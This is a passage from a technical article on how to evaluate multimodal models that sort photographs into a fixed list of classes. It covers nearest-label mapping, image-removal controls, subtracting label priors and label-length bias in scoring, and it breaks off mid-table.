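Kisel and colleagues call the last type "Wrong", but they define it as whatever is left over, without reference to the image. It includes both "camera lens", which was true of its photograph, and "seagull", which was not. It would also include any misspelled label, and "sofa" if the permitted name were "couch".

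GPT-4o's 907 leftover answers are therefore not a count of hallucinations. The true number could even be higher, because some of the 582 partial labels may be wrong too. The only way to count the hallucinations is to compare the answers with the photographs.

An image-tagging model can provide a rough automatic check of whether an answer names something in the picture. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* used one called RAM++ to tag everything it could find in each picture. Between 30 and 60 percent of the answers marked wrong, depending on the model tested, closely matched one of the tags. The models tested had no list to follow, and RAM++ can make mistakes, so these percentages don't apply directly to Kisel's leftovers. But they show how often an answer can disagree with the key and still name something in the picture.

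### Sorting by meaning

A useful sort has to go by what the answer means as well as how it is spelled. The categories below cover most cases.

| Kind of answer | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or format fault | "Touchng jaw" | Spelling and format rules |
| Another name for the label | "mountain lion" for "cougar" | Table of synonyms, or a judge |
| Broader name | "dog" for a Tibetan mastiff | Judge |
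| Something the list omits | "camera lens" | Look at the image |
| Wrong or absent object | "seagull" for an albatross | Look at the image |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | List of phrases |

In *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines*, Yen (2026) tested how reliable a judge is when it sees only the words. Yen's object detection system uses a language model to name the objects in a photograph and a detector to draw a box around each one. Yen scored the system on COCO, a dataset with boxes for only 80 categories, and almost half of the system's detections had names outside those categories.

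Yen had language models sort 771 of these names by their relation to the COCO category whose boxes they most often overlapped. The three options were a synonym for the category, a more specific name, and a name for something different, such as a helmet on a person. A human also sorted 50 of the names. Cohen's kappa between the human and the main model judge was 0.51, below the minimum of 0.6 that Yen had set in advance, so Yen did not report the three-way results.

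Agreement improved when Yen merged synonyms and more specific names into one category, "same object". It reached 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80 in three runs, which used two judge models and two prompts. These figures are rough, because Yen decided to merge the categories after seeing the first result and calculated agreement from only 37 names. They suggest that a language model is fairly good at deciding whether two names refer to the same thing and less good at saying how the names are related. If a test depends on separating synonyms from broader names, people should make that distinction. The work is manageable because the same names recur. Yen's system produced 13,156 boxes with names outside the 80 categories, but the judges had only 771 different names to sort.

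The image check also needs people. In Yen's study, annotators examined samples of the 12,139 boxes that had failed to match COCO's. Between about two thirds and just over three quarters of the failures were real objects that COCO doesn't annotate, so calling every failure a hallucination would have been wrong most of the time. The share of real objects could be much lower in a closed-list test, because Yen's system was free to name anything.

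Annotators need precise instructions for this work. One of Yen's annotators counted areas of sky, wall and field as objects, although the written rules excluded them, and Yen replaced that annotator after seeing the results. The estimate was 83 percent from the first annotator's labels and 77 percent from the replacement's. The same problem would arise in a classification test with an answer such as "beach", which may describe the background correctly without naming the main object.

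**Credit for broader names.** Counting "dog" as simply right or wrong for a Tibetan mastiff loses information either way. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues give partial credit by using a taxonomy, a tree in which each category sits below a broader one. Let $A(x)$ be the set that contains category $x$ and every category above it. For an answer $p$ and a correct label $g$, hierarchical precision and recall are

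$$hP = \frac{|A(p) \cap A(g)|}{|A(p)|}, \qquad hR = \frac{|A(p) \cap A(g)|}{|A(g)|}$$

In one of their examples, a model answers "a mode of transport" for a picture of a train. The answer is true, so its precision is 1, but it matches only three of the four categories on the path to "train", so its recall is 0.75. These measures can change a ranking considerably. LLaVA came last of eight models on wildlife photographs by exact match, but it had high precision because its answers were often vague but true.

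Partial credit is useful for describing how far off the answers are, but it can't replace a count of false answers. When a picture of Stirling Castle was labeled as the Château de Ranrouët, a French castle, the answer scored 0.83 on both measures because the two castles share most of their path through the tree. This false answer has higher recall than the true but vague one about the train.

### Nearest-label mapping

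After sorting, an evaluator may still want a permitted label for every image, to calculate accuracy or because a program needs one. Kisel and colleagues use nearest-label mapping for this and call the resulting test CW+ ("closed world plus"). The alternative is constrained decoding, which prevents off-list answers.

*BlueGlass* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of AI systems, sets out the calculation. A text encoder $f$ turns the answer $o$ and each label $c$ on the list $C$ into vectors. The mapped label is the one whose vector has the largest inner product with the answer's:

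$$\hat{y} = \underset{c \in C}{\arg\max}\; f(o)^{\mathsf{T}} f(c)$$

If all the vectors have length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the answer is "Brooklyn bridge", and the encoder gives it invented similarities of 0.83 to "suspension bridge", 0.78 to "steel arch bridge", 0.66 to "viaduct" and 0.58 to "pier". The mapped answer is "suspension bridge", the most similar label. The mapping doesn't use the photograph, so "Brooklyn bridge" becomes "suspension bridge" even if the photograph shows a viaduct.

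Kisel's team maps only the off-list answers back to the list. It puts the text into several CLIP-style templates, encodes each one, and averages the resulting vectors.

**Choosing the encoder.** The encoder and the templates can matter as much as the choice of model. Kisel and colleagues compared three encoders on answers that the models gave without a list, so every answer had to be mapped to a label. The table shows accuracy against the official labels when templates are used.

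| Model | Sentence-BERT (%) | SigLIP 2 (%) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 31.9 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 53.1 | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 56.6 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 60.4 | 65.8 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 64.8 | 70.9 | 70.3 |

Sentence-BERT, the oldest of the three, was the worst for every model. Templates also made a large difference. Without them, Qwen3-VL's best score fell from 68.7 to 59.3 percent, although its answers were the same. The effect is smaller in a closed-list test because most answers don't need mapping.

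Kisel's team then used whichever encoder gave each model the highest score on these same images. The choice hardly matters for most of the models, because their two best encoders are within 0.6 points of each other, but it changes Qwen3-VL's score by 2.9 points. Someone comparing models should fix one encoder in advance, so that a difference between encoders isn't mistaken for a difference between models.

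An evaluator might also want to leave an answer unmapped when no label is close enough. This requires a similarity threshold, and a suitable value for one encoder can be useless for another. Yen found that CLIP gives "banana" and "airplane" a similarity of 0.73, so a threshold of 0.7 would treat them as a match.

Yen showed the problem by shuffling the predicted names among the detections and scoring them again. With CLIP, the score, which averages results over thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, fell only from 0.46 to 0.33, even though the names now had nothing to do with the objects. With Sentence-BERT, it fell from 0.22 to almost zero. Sentence-BERT therefore seems much better suited to a threshold, although it was the worst of Kisel's three encoders at picking the nearest label. Shuffling the answers is easy, and evaluators should test any threshold this way before they trust it.

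**How often mapping succeeds.** Kisel and colleagues' published success rates are too high because they include photographs with no valid label. Every answer to such a photograph counts as correct, so an off-list answer counts as "correctly mapped" whatever label it receives. The table leaves out these off-list answers, including 220 from GPT-4o.

| Model | Published success rate (%) | Off-list answers, images with a valid label | Mapped to a valid label | Corrected success rate (%) |
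|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 30.6 | 237 | 49 | 20.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.6 | 1,427 | 334 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 38.8 | 2,965 | 950 | 32.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5 | 7,792 | 3,148 | 40.4 |

The team's figures for the gain in accuracy don't have this problem, because the photographs without a valid label already counted as correct before the mapping. GPT-4o's 334 successes among 31,250 images raise its accuracy, measured against the new labels, by 1.1 points, from 81.3 to 82.4 percent. Qwen3-VL gains 3.0 points, LLaVA-OneVision 10.1, and InternVL3.5 0.2.

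Mapping recovers half of the accuracy that LLaVA-OneVision loses when the full list is in its prompt, as measured against the official labels. The other half must come from wrong choices on the list and off-list answers that mapping failed to correct.

For all four models, mapping fails more often than it succeeds. It gave 1,093 of GPT-4o's off-list answers and 4,644 of LLaVA-OneVision's a label that was not valid for the photograph. These look just like on-list errors in the mapped results, so a reader who had only those results would conclude that the models never left the list and often confused one class with another.

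### Rescued synonyms and lucky hits

Even a successful mapping can be misleading, though some mappings do recover correct answers. Mapping "mountain lion" to "cougar" changes only the wording of an answer that was already right. When Zhai's team mapped "The airplane is 8." to "airplane", they recovered an object that the model had correctly named.

But if the model answers "seagull" for an albatross and the nearest label is "albatross", mapping makes the answer correct, and the model gets credit for a bird it didn't name. The same would happen if the model had made little use of the image and answered "seagull" because gulls are common at the seaside. The label nearest to an invented object is often plausible for the scene, so mapping can turn an invention into a correct answer by luck.

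Shared words can also produce correct matches by accident. When Kisel and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to find the class names closest to "lens cap", it returned "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap". An encoder that relies this much on wording might map "camera lens" to "lens cap", which would match the answer key even though the multimodal model had named the lens and not its cap.

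Partial labels fall in between. If a model answers "bridge" for a suspension bridge and the mapping returns "suspension bridge", the model deserves credit for identifying a bridge. The encoder added the type without access to the picture, and it would have mapped "bridge" to the same label if the picture had shown a steel arch bridge.

An evaluator can separate rescues from luck by listing each distinct off-list answer beside its mapped label and asking whether the two names mean the same thing. For example, "mountain lion" and "cougar" do, but "seagull" and "albatross" do not. Whoever judges the pairs should not see the photograph or the answer key, because knowing that the mapped label is correct makes it tempting to accept the pair. Yen's language models agreed fairly well with a human on this same-or-different judgement, so a model could judge most of the pairs and a person could check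 a sample. The evaluator should leave abstentions out of the mapping, since "I don't know" has no meaningful nearest label.

Mapped answers need more checking when they contribute more of a model's score. GPT-4o's accuracy would fall by only 1.1 points even if all 334 of its successful mappings were luck. Mapping contributes 10.1 of LLaVA-OneVision's 62.8 points, about a sixth, and nobody has reported how many of its 3,148 successful mappings were more than luck.

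## Testing whether a wrong label came from the image

Suppose a model answers "steel arch bridge" for a photograph of a suspension bridge. The photograph may have led the model to confuse two similar structures, as any classifier might. Or the model may tend to give that answer whenever a prompt lists several bridges, regardless of the photograph. Only the second error would count as a baseless guess, but the list test can't distinguish them because both produce the same answer.

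*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) counts a model as ignoring the image completely if its probabilities for the possible answers are the same whatever image it receives. A single answer can't show this, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image and treats the comparison as indirect evidence.

Asking the model for an explanation or a confidence score doesn't help much. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images, and the models described visual details that read just like descriptions of real pictures. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to classify breast X-rays and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. One of them, MedGemma, still reported an average confidence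 of about 95 on one task after the researchers replaced or removed the X-ray.

### How close the wrong label is to the right one

The cheapest test needs only the answers and the answer key. If the wrong label names something similar to the object, an honest confusion is plausible. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* sorts answers into four groups along these lines:

| Group | Example |
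|---|---|
| Correct and specific | "mobile phone" for a cellphone |
| Correct but generic | "dog" for a pug |
| Wrong but specific | "pug" for a Pomeranian |
| Wrong and generic | "sofa" for a Dalmatian |

A language model judges whether the answer is correct. The answer counts as specific if some part of it has a text-embedding similarity of at least 0.6 to the label, a threshold the researchers call arbitrary. Answers in the last group are far from the label but not necessarily generic, so the group's name is misleading. For example, "sofa" is no more generic than "Dalmatian".

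The study gave its models no list of labels. In a closed-list task, most on-list errors would fall into the two "wrong" groups, and genuine confusions, such as mistaking a trombone for a euphonium, would be "wrong but specific". Overly general answers usually aren't on the list, unless it contains both a broad class and a narrower one, such as "mushroom" and "agaric". Such answers often reflect the question as much as the model's ability. When the researchers named the category, such as flower, car or pet, instead of asking about an object ("What type of flower is in this image?"), an average of 12.5 percent of the generic answers became specific.

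Similarity between words is a poor guide to similarity between pictures. In the four-option test by Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 95.9 percent when the wrong options were the class names closest in meaning to the correct one, according to BERT, but only 90.7 percent when they came from the confusion matrix of EVA-02, the conventional classifier. A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier gives each answer for each correct label.

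EVA-02's confusion matrix is a useful comparison because EVA-02 has no language model, so its confusions can't come from a preference for familiar phrases. They can still come from bad training labels, as they probably did with the ferrets. Multimodal models also fail on different classes. When Kisel's team compared accuracy class by class, the multimodal models resembled conventional classifiers less than the CLIP-style models did. An error that EVA-02 never makes may therefore still have come from the image.

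The multimodal model's confusion matrix is another clue. Confusion between two classes that look alike produces high counts in one or two cells, while a label that the model favours regardless of the image fills a whole column, because the model chooses it for many unrelated classes. Wang and colleagues found such a label in their study of small gestures. When they scored each label by its probability, MiMo-VL ranked "Buckle button, pulling shirt collar, adjusting tie" first for nearly every clip.

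The closeness of a wrong label to the right one can mislead in both directions. InternVL3.5 recognised all 65 ferrets in the weasel-family test and none of the 28 polecats. If it called the polecats "domestic ferret", a closeness test would count those errors as misclassifications because the two animals are close relatives. But the model could have given the same answer if it had learned from the image only that the animal was some kind of weasel, and then picked the more familiar name.

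A distant label can also come from the image. Two conventional classifiers labeled the photograph of a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble as "snorkel". They had no prompt, so the label must have depended on the picture.

### Removing or altering the image

A more direct test changes the image and keeps the text the same. HallusionBench, from 2023, established this approach by asking the same question about an original picture, an edited version and, for some questions, no picture. If an edit should change the answer but the model gives the same one, it may be relying on what it learned from text.

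In a newer study, Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos. Without the visual input, the models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat the leading multimodal models and the average radiologist on a held-out test.

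Those questions contain clues that a list of class names doesn't. When the list is fixed, removing the image makes every request identical, so a model with no randomness gives the same answer every time. If the test has 1,000 equally common classes, that answer is right at most 0.1 percent of the time. The accuracy without images is therefore almost useless, but the answer itself is worth recording. If the same label accounts for a large share of the model's on-list errors when it has the images, many of those errors may be guesses. Repeating the request with some randomness will show whether the model has several such labels.

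When some classes are more common than others, a model can score well by always giving the same answer. In Nam's main dataset, 59.4 percent of the X-rays have the same BI-RADS category, a standard code for what the radiologist found and what should happen next. Always giving that category would have beaten all four models, the best of which scored 42.4 percent.

**Interpreting an unchanged answer.** A model can give the same answer with and without the image by coincidence. Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the tested models gets right without the image. With three models, this removed 77 percent of MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images with five options each. But at least one of three models guessing independently at random would be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49 percent, of the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language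 Models to Decline* reports that at least one of five models was right without the image on 46.1 percent of questions, a figure that lucky guesses could also inflate. The accuracy gained from the image is more informative. In that study, it ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten subject areas.

Even when the match isn't a coincidence, the model may have used the image and still reached the answer it would have guessed without it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture and measured the margin between the two answers, $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$. Blacking out the object often left the answer at "yes" but reduced the margin. An evaluator with access to the probabilities should therefore compare them as well as the answers.

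The prompt should stay the same when the image is removed. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that a model answers differently when it behaves as though an image were present. A test worded this way could therefore underestimate how much the model normally relies on the text.

As controls, Nam and colleagues replaced the X-ray with an unrelated photograph or a blank grey image, or removed it entirely. They also added the option "None of the above", which was the right answer in all three cases. The table shows how often each model chose this option when classifying by BI-RADS category.

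| Model | With the real X-ray (%) | Average of the three controls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8 | 91.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7 | 91.0 |

Lingshu rejected the list on about 62 percent of trials with the unrelated photograph and almost never on the others. A test that used only blank images would have missed this. Qwen2-VL's 91.7 percent rejection rate is less impressive because the model also rejected the list for most real X-rays.

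InternVL3's answers changed the most when the X-ray was removed, but it classified only about 8 percent of the real X-rays correctly. It could evidently detect whether a breast X-ray was present without being able to classify it. A changed answer shows that something in the image affected the output, but that may not be the part that distinguishes one label from another.

A changed answer may not show even that much, because some models change their answers for trivial reasons. When Nam's team kept the same X-ray but shuffled the options and added fillers such as "Not Applicable", between 40 and 99 percent of answers changed. Some of those changes were switches to the fillers. Still, an evaluator should first measure how often answers change when the image stays the same, both when the question is repeated exactly and when the labels are reordered.

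Editing part of an image can show which part affected the model's answer. Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace only the object the question asked about with something unrelated, so that the correct answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" for between 27 and 63 percent of the pictures, although models were close to chance when they had no image. The rest of the scene was apparently enough to suggest the missing object.

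Some errors fall between a confusion and a baseless guess because they depend on the image but not on the object. If a model answers "seagull" for any white shape beside the sea, removing the image will change its answer and make the error look like a confusion about the bird. Replacing the bird with another white shape and keeping the sea would leave the answer unchanged, showing that it didn't depend on the bird.

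Pictures that contradict expectations offer a similar test without editing. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced pictures with noise, and models still answered an average of about 95 percent of ordinary questions correctly. They did much worse on questions about scenes that defy common sense, where the likely answer is wrong. When a model chooses from a list of classes, the equivalent test would use photographs of objects in unusual places.

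### Subtracting the preference for a label

If a model favours some labels whatever the picture, an evaluator can measure that preference and remove it. Zhang and colleagues did this by computing the probability of every class name twice, once with the image and once with only the prompt. They then chose the label $y$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(y) = t\,p(y \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}) + (1-t)\,p(y \mid \text{prompt})$$

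The number $t$ sets the strength of the correction. At $t = 1$, the second term disappears and the score is the probability with the image. When $t > 1$, the second term is negative, so the formula subtracts the preference. A value between 0 and 1 would add to the preference.

The correction raised accuracy for two older models on all four datasets:

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5, uncorrected (%) | LLaVA-1.5, corrected (%) | BLIP2, uncorrected (%) | BLIP2, corrected (%) |
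|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 35.3 | 47.6 | 5.1 | 38.7 |
| Flowers102 | 16.5 | 26.8 | 19.9 | 54.1 |
| StanfordCars | 18.2 | 48.8 | 1.2 | 69.2 |
| Caltech101 | 65.6 | 85.6 | 12.3 | 70.3 |

On ImageNet, the correction reduced LLaVA-1.5's error rate from 64.7 to 52.4 percent. It therefore fixed at least 19 percent of the model's errors, and more if it also made some correct answers wrong. For the errors it fixed, the image supported the right label, but the model's bias toward another label outweighed that evidence.

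Here is an invented example for a photograph of a steel arch bridge. The last three columns show the probabilities after different corrections, the first of which is Zhang's formula with $t = 2$.

| Label | With image, $p$ | Without image, $q$ | $2p - q$ | $p/q$ | $p/\sqrt{q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| suspension bridge | **0.40** | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| steel arch bridge | 0.35 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 3.50 | **1.11** |
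| viaduct | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 | **4.00** | 0.89 |
| pier | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Without a correction, the model wrongly answers "suspension bridge". It would have given that label a probability of 0.60 with no picture, and the photograph lowered that probability. Subtracting this no-picture preference changes the answer to "steel arch bridge".

**Why division can work better or worse.** Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, divide by the preference instead of subtracting it. Their reason comes from Bayes' rule:

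$$p(\text{image} \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{image})\,p(\text{image})}{p(y)}$$

Since $p(\text{image})$ is the same for every label, dividing $p(y \mid \text{image})$ by $p(y)$ ranks the labels by $p(\text{image} \mid y)$, the probability of the image given the label. This ranking is best if the labels are equally common in the test, as in ImageNet, and if each kind of object looks much the same in the test as in the training data.

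Full division tends to overrate labels that the model rarely uses. In the example, it ranks "viaduct" first because that label's probability rose fourfold from a very low base. Lin and colleagues therefore divide by $p(y)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows the result for $\alpha = 0.5$. On ImageNet, full division raised the accuracy of BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP2, from 18.6 to 36.2 percent. Accuracy reached 40.0 percent when they tuned $\alpha$ to 0.67 using a few labelled examples.

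The correction can also greatly reduce accuracy. On ARO-Flickr, which asks a model to pick the true caption from a set where the others have their words scrambled, full division cut accuracy from 99.5 to 44.5 percent. It removed a preference for normal English that the task needed. The same could happen in a sorting task where most photographs belong to a few classes, because a preference for those classes would be useful.

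**Testing one error at a time.** Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a check on individual errors. They give the model a blank input and subtract its score for the correct label, $c$, from its score for the wrong label it chose, $w$:

$$A = \log p(w \mid \text{blank}) - \log p(c \mid \text{blank})$$

(They average each log probability over the label's tokens.) If $A$ is positive, the model favoured the wrong label on the blank input. In the bridge example, $A$ is $\log(0.60/0.10)$, or about 1.79. With the photograph, the difference is $\log(0.40/0.35)$, or about 0.13, so the photograph greatly reduced the model's preference for the wrong label but did not reverse it. If $A$ were negative, the model would have favoured the right label on the blank input, so the picture must have caused the error.

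A positive $A$ is not enough to tell where the wrong label came from, because the picture may have pushed the model further towards it. Comparing the differences with and without the picture shows whether it did. Wang's team also used a second control, repeating one frame of the clip so that the person was visible but still. This revealed a partly different set of errors, caused by how the person looked rather than by the gesture. For photographs, a picture with the object removed could serve as this control.

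Label preferences were a large part of the problem in that study. Subtracting the blank-input scores raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy, averaged over the gesture classes, from 3.6 to 20.4 percent. Most of its answers were still wrong, so removing the preference was not enough to make it recognise gestures reliably.

These methods need the probability of every label, which many commercial models don't provide. Their results also depend on how one handles labels of different lengths. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which deals mainly with text, recommends adjusting each label's probability for its length before dividing by the preference. Models can also react differently to a blank image, a noise image and no image, so it helps to check that an error is classified the same way whichever one is used to measure the preference.

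### Batches of one class

Other images in the same request can also influence the answer. Kisel and colleagues sent 6,250 photographs, ten from each of 625 classes, to two models in batches. In one run the batches mixed classes at random, and in the other all the photographs in a batch came from a single official class.

| Model | Batches | Accuracy, official labels (%) | Accuracy, new labels (%) | Off-list answers |
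|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | mixed | 75.8 | 80.8 | 324 |
| GPT-4o | one class | 86.0 | 84.6 | 155 |
| Qwen3-VL | mixed | 63.5 | 70.8 | 734 |
| Qwen3-VL | one class | 77.0 | 78.2 | 470 |

Both models seemed to improve much more when every photograph in a batch came from the same class, because they often gave the whole batch one label. Some of the improvement may be real, since nine other pictures of laptops can help a model identify an unclear tenth. But GPT-4o gained 10.3 points when scored against the official labels and only 3.8 against the new ones. If the photographs had simply become easier to recognise, the two gains should have been closer.

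The difference comes from photographs with the wrong official label. Suppose nine pictures in a batch show piers and the tenth, also labelled "pier", shows a suspension bridge. A model that repeats "pier" ten times gets full marks under the official labels, although its last answer is wrong. In the one-class batches, GPT-4o matched the official label more often than it gave a valid answer under the new labels, by 1.4 percent of the images. GPT-4o therefore gave the official label to at least 89 photographs in which the annotators had found no such object.

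A correct answer can therefore depend as little on the image as a wrong one. In an example from Nam and colleagues, InternVL3 put an X-ray in BI-RADS category 0, which means that the patient needs further imaging. This matched the answer key, but the model's explanation described a normal breast, which would be category 1. MedGemma also described the breast in the same X-ray as normal and answered category 1, so it was marked wrong even though its answer followed from its description.

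An evaluator could measure the influence of neighbouring images by sending a photograph in a batch with nine from another class, and then sending it alone. If the model labels it correctly alone but gives it the neighbours' label in the batch, the error came from the batch. Likewise, a correct label should not count as evidence that the model can recognise the object if the photograph gets that label only when its neighbours share it.

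## Keeping the model on the list, and what that hides

An off-list answer is easy to see. If an evaluator prevents it, the model still gives the photograph a label. If that label is wrong, it looks like any other on-list error, even though the model's first choice was not on the list. Methods for preventing off-list answers range from a plain instruction, which a model can fail to follow, to constrained decoding, which allows only labels on the list.

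### Stating the labels and the format

The simplest way to keep a model on the list is to include the labels in the prompt and specify the form of the reply. Zhang, Soualah and Amira (2026), in *Multitask Jet Analysis with Vision-Language Models*, measured how well this works on pictures that the models could not interpret. Four open models had to sort 24,000 pictures of jets, narrow sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, into ten equally common categories. One prompt contained only the question. The other listed the ten labels and required a reply in JSON, a structured text format. A reply was invalid if the team's software couldn't extract exactly one permitted label from it.

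| Model | Invalid, question only (%) | Invalid, labels and format stated (%) | Recall, labels and format stated (%) | Average F1, labels and format stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.8 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.1 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 99.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 100.0 | 64.9 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

No model could have guessed that the team wanted labels such as "Hbb" and "Tbqq", so the first column doesn't show that the models ignored instructions. The second column shows that the fuller prompt solved the format problem for three of the four models. But recall, the share of each category's jets that a model labelled correctly, stayed near the 10 percent expected from guessing.

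The F1 scores suggest that the models were not even guessing at random. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a label's uses that are correct. Random guessing would give an average F1 of about 10 percent. A model that gave every jet the same label would have 100 percent recall and 10 percent precision on that category, for an F1 of 18 percent, and zero on the other nine. Its average would be 1.8 percent, the score Gemma4-E4B got. The prompt had replaced its invalid replies with one permitted label repeated thousands of times. After training on 200,000 labelled jets, the same model reached 75 percent recall, so the pictures contained the necessary information.

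The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) told several text models to output one option from a list and nothing else. On a set of customers' questions to a bank, 99.8 percent of Gemma3 12B's answers were valid, compared with 6.6 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's. A model can also follow the instruction less often if it reasons first. On a dataset with 42 labels for types of question, Gemma3's valid answers fell from 99.5 to 36.6 percent and its accuracy from 63.6 to 22.9 percent when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

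Software can enforce the format of a reply without limiting the model to the listed labels. Kisel and colleagues used OpenAI's interface to fix the structure of GPT-4o's replies, and told the model to use only the class names provided. GPT-4o still gave names that weren't on the list for some images, because the class name field accepted any text.

### Lettered options

Lettered options also keep a model's answers on the list, but how much easier they make the task depends on the wrong options. Kisel and colleagues gave four models the same 625 photographs with different sets of options. The table shows how often their answers matched the official labels.

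| Model | Three random wrong options (%) | Three with similar names (%) | Three that a classifier confuses with the right one (%) | Full list of names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3 | 88.6 | 79.9 | 42.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3 | 93.1 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 74.7 |

The four models are within 0.4 points of each other with random options, but the best and worst are 32 points apart with the full list. Random options hide the difference because they rarely include the label a model would confuse with the right one. If a class has one close look-alike among the other 999, three random options will include it 0.3 percent of the time.

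Adding more random options helps only a little. The 25 random wrong options in the test by Liu and colleagues would include that look-alike only 2.5 percent of the time. CLIP can't answer outside its list, so its scores show the effect of the easier choice alone. It scored 96.3 percent on ImageNet in Liu's 26-option test and 74.8 percent when Zhang and colleagues had it choose among all 1,000 classes, with slightly different prompts.

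Lettered options can also turn a wrong label into a correct answer. In 88 of the 625 photographs, the annotators had not found the object named by the official label. When the other options were random, GPT-4o still agreed with the official label on 99.6 percent of all 625. That allows only two or three disagreements, so it must have chosen the official label for at least 85 of the 88. Valid labels existed for 55 of these photographs, but Kisel's team had excluded them from the other options. If the only choices for a suspension bridge are "pier", "teapot", "trombone" and "beagle", a good model will choose "pier", and an answer key that mislabels the bridge as "pier" will mark it correct.

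Anyone using this format should therefore draw the wrong options from a classifier's confusion matrix, leave out any label that is also valid for the image, and repeat the test with the options in different orders. The format is harder to use outside a test, because nobody knows the right label for a new photograph and so nobody can guarantee that the options include it. A CLIP-style classifier could supply a shortlist, but if the shortlist omits the right label, the multimodal model can only choose a wrong one.

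### Numbers instead of names

Asking for a label's number instead of its name keeps most models on the full list, and it shortens the replies, which makes them cheaper. But all four models became less accurate when Kisel's team tried it. Separating the errors shows what replaced the off-list answers:

| Model | Off-list answers that disappeared | On-list errors, names | On-list errors, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
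| LLaVA-OneVision | 168 | 191 | 577 |
| Qwen3-VL | 61 | 163 | 325 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 138 | 186 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0 | 221 | 259 |

For every model, on-list errors rose by more than off-list answers fell. Qwen3-VL lost 61 off-list answers and gained 162 on-list errors, so it gave a wrong number for at least 101 photographs that it had labelled correctly by name.

These new errors probably have little to do with vision. The model has to find the right entry among 1,000 and copy its number, and a mistake in either step can produce a class unrelated to the photograph. An evaluator comparing that class with the photograph would probably call the answer a hallucination, even if the model had recognised the object. Asking for both the number and the name would reveal many of these mistakes, because the two would disagree.

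### Scoring every label

An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can compute the probability of each permitted label and select the most probable one, instead of having the model write an answer. This excludes off-list answers and makes the multimodal model work much like CLIP.

The difficulty is comparing labels of different lengths. Let $p_i$ be the probability of a label's $i$th token, given the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. For a label $y$ with $n$ tokens, the two usual scores are

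$$S_{\text{sum}}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i, \qquad S_{\text{avg}}(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

Summing the log-probabilities of each label's tokens ranks the labels by the product of their token probabilities, which is the probability of each whole label. Averaging the log-probabilities ranks the labels by the geometric mean of their token probabilities.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* shows that the sum and the average are biased in different ways. The sum favours short labels because every extra token multiplies the label's probability by a number below one. When Llama 3.1 sorted questions by topic using the sum, it chose "Health" and "Sports" far too often. The average favours labels with predictable endings. With this score, Llama overused "Business & Finance", because "Finance" is almost certain to follow "Business &" and so raises the label's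 average.

These invented figures show how each score can fail. The higher value in each pair is in bold.

| Photograph | Label | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel arch bridge | steel arch bridge | 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.09 | **0.45** |
| Steel arch bridge | pier | 0.10 | **0.10** | 0.10 |
| Pier | suspension bridge | 0.20, 0.98 | 0.20 | **0.44** |
| Pier | pier | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.40 |

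On the first photograph, the product wrongly selects "pier". The probability of "arch" is only 0.50 because "steel bridge", an off-list name for the same object, takes some of the permitted label's probability. On the second photograph, the geometric mean wrongly selects "suspension bridge", although the model assigned "pier" twice the probability.

Zhang and colleagues tried both scores on two older models. A range in the third column covers two ways of ordering the labels in the prompt.

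| Model and dataset | Written answer, no list (%) | Written answer, list in prompt (%) | Summed score (%) | Averaged score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
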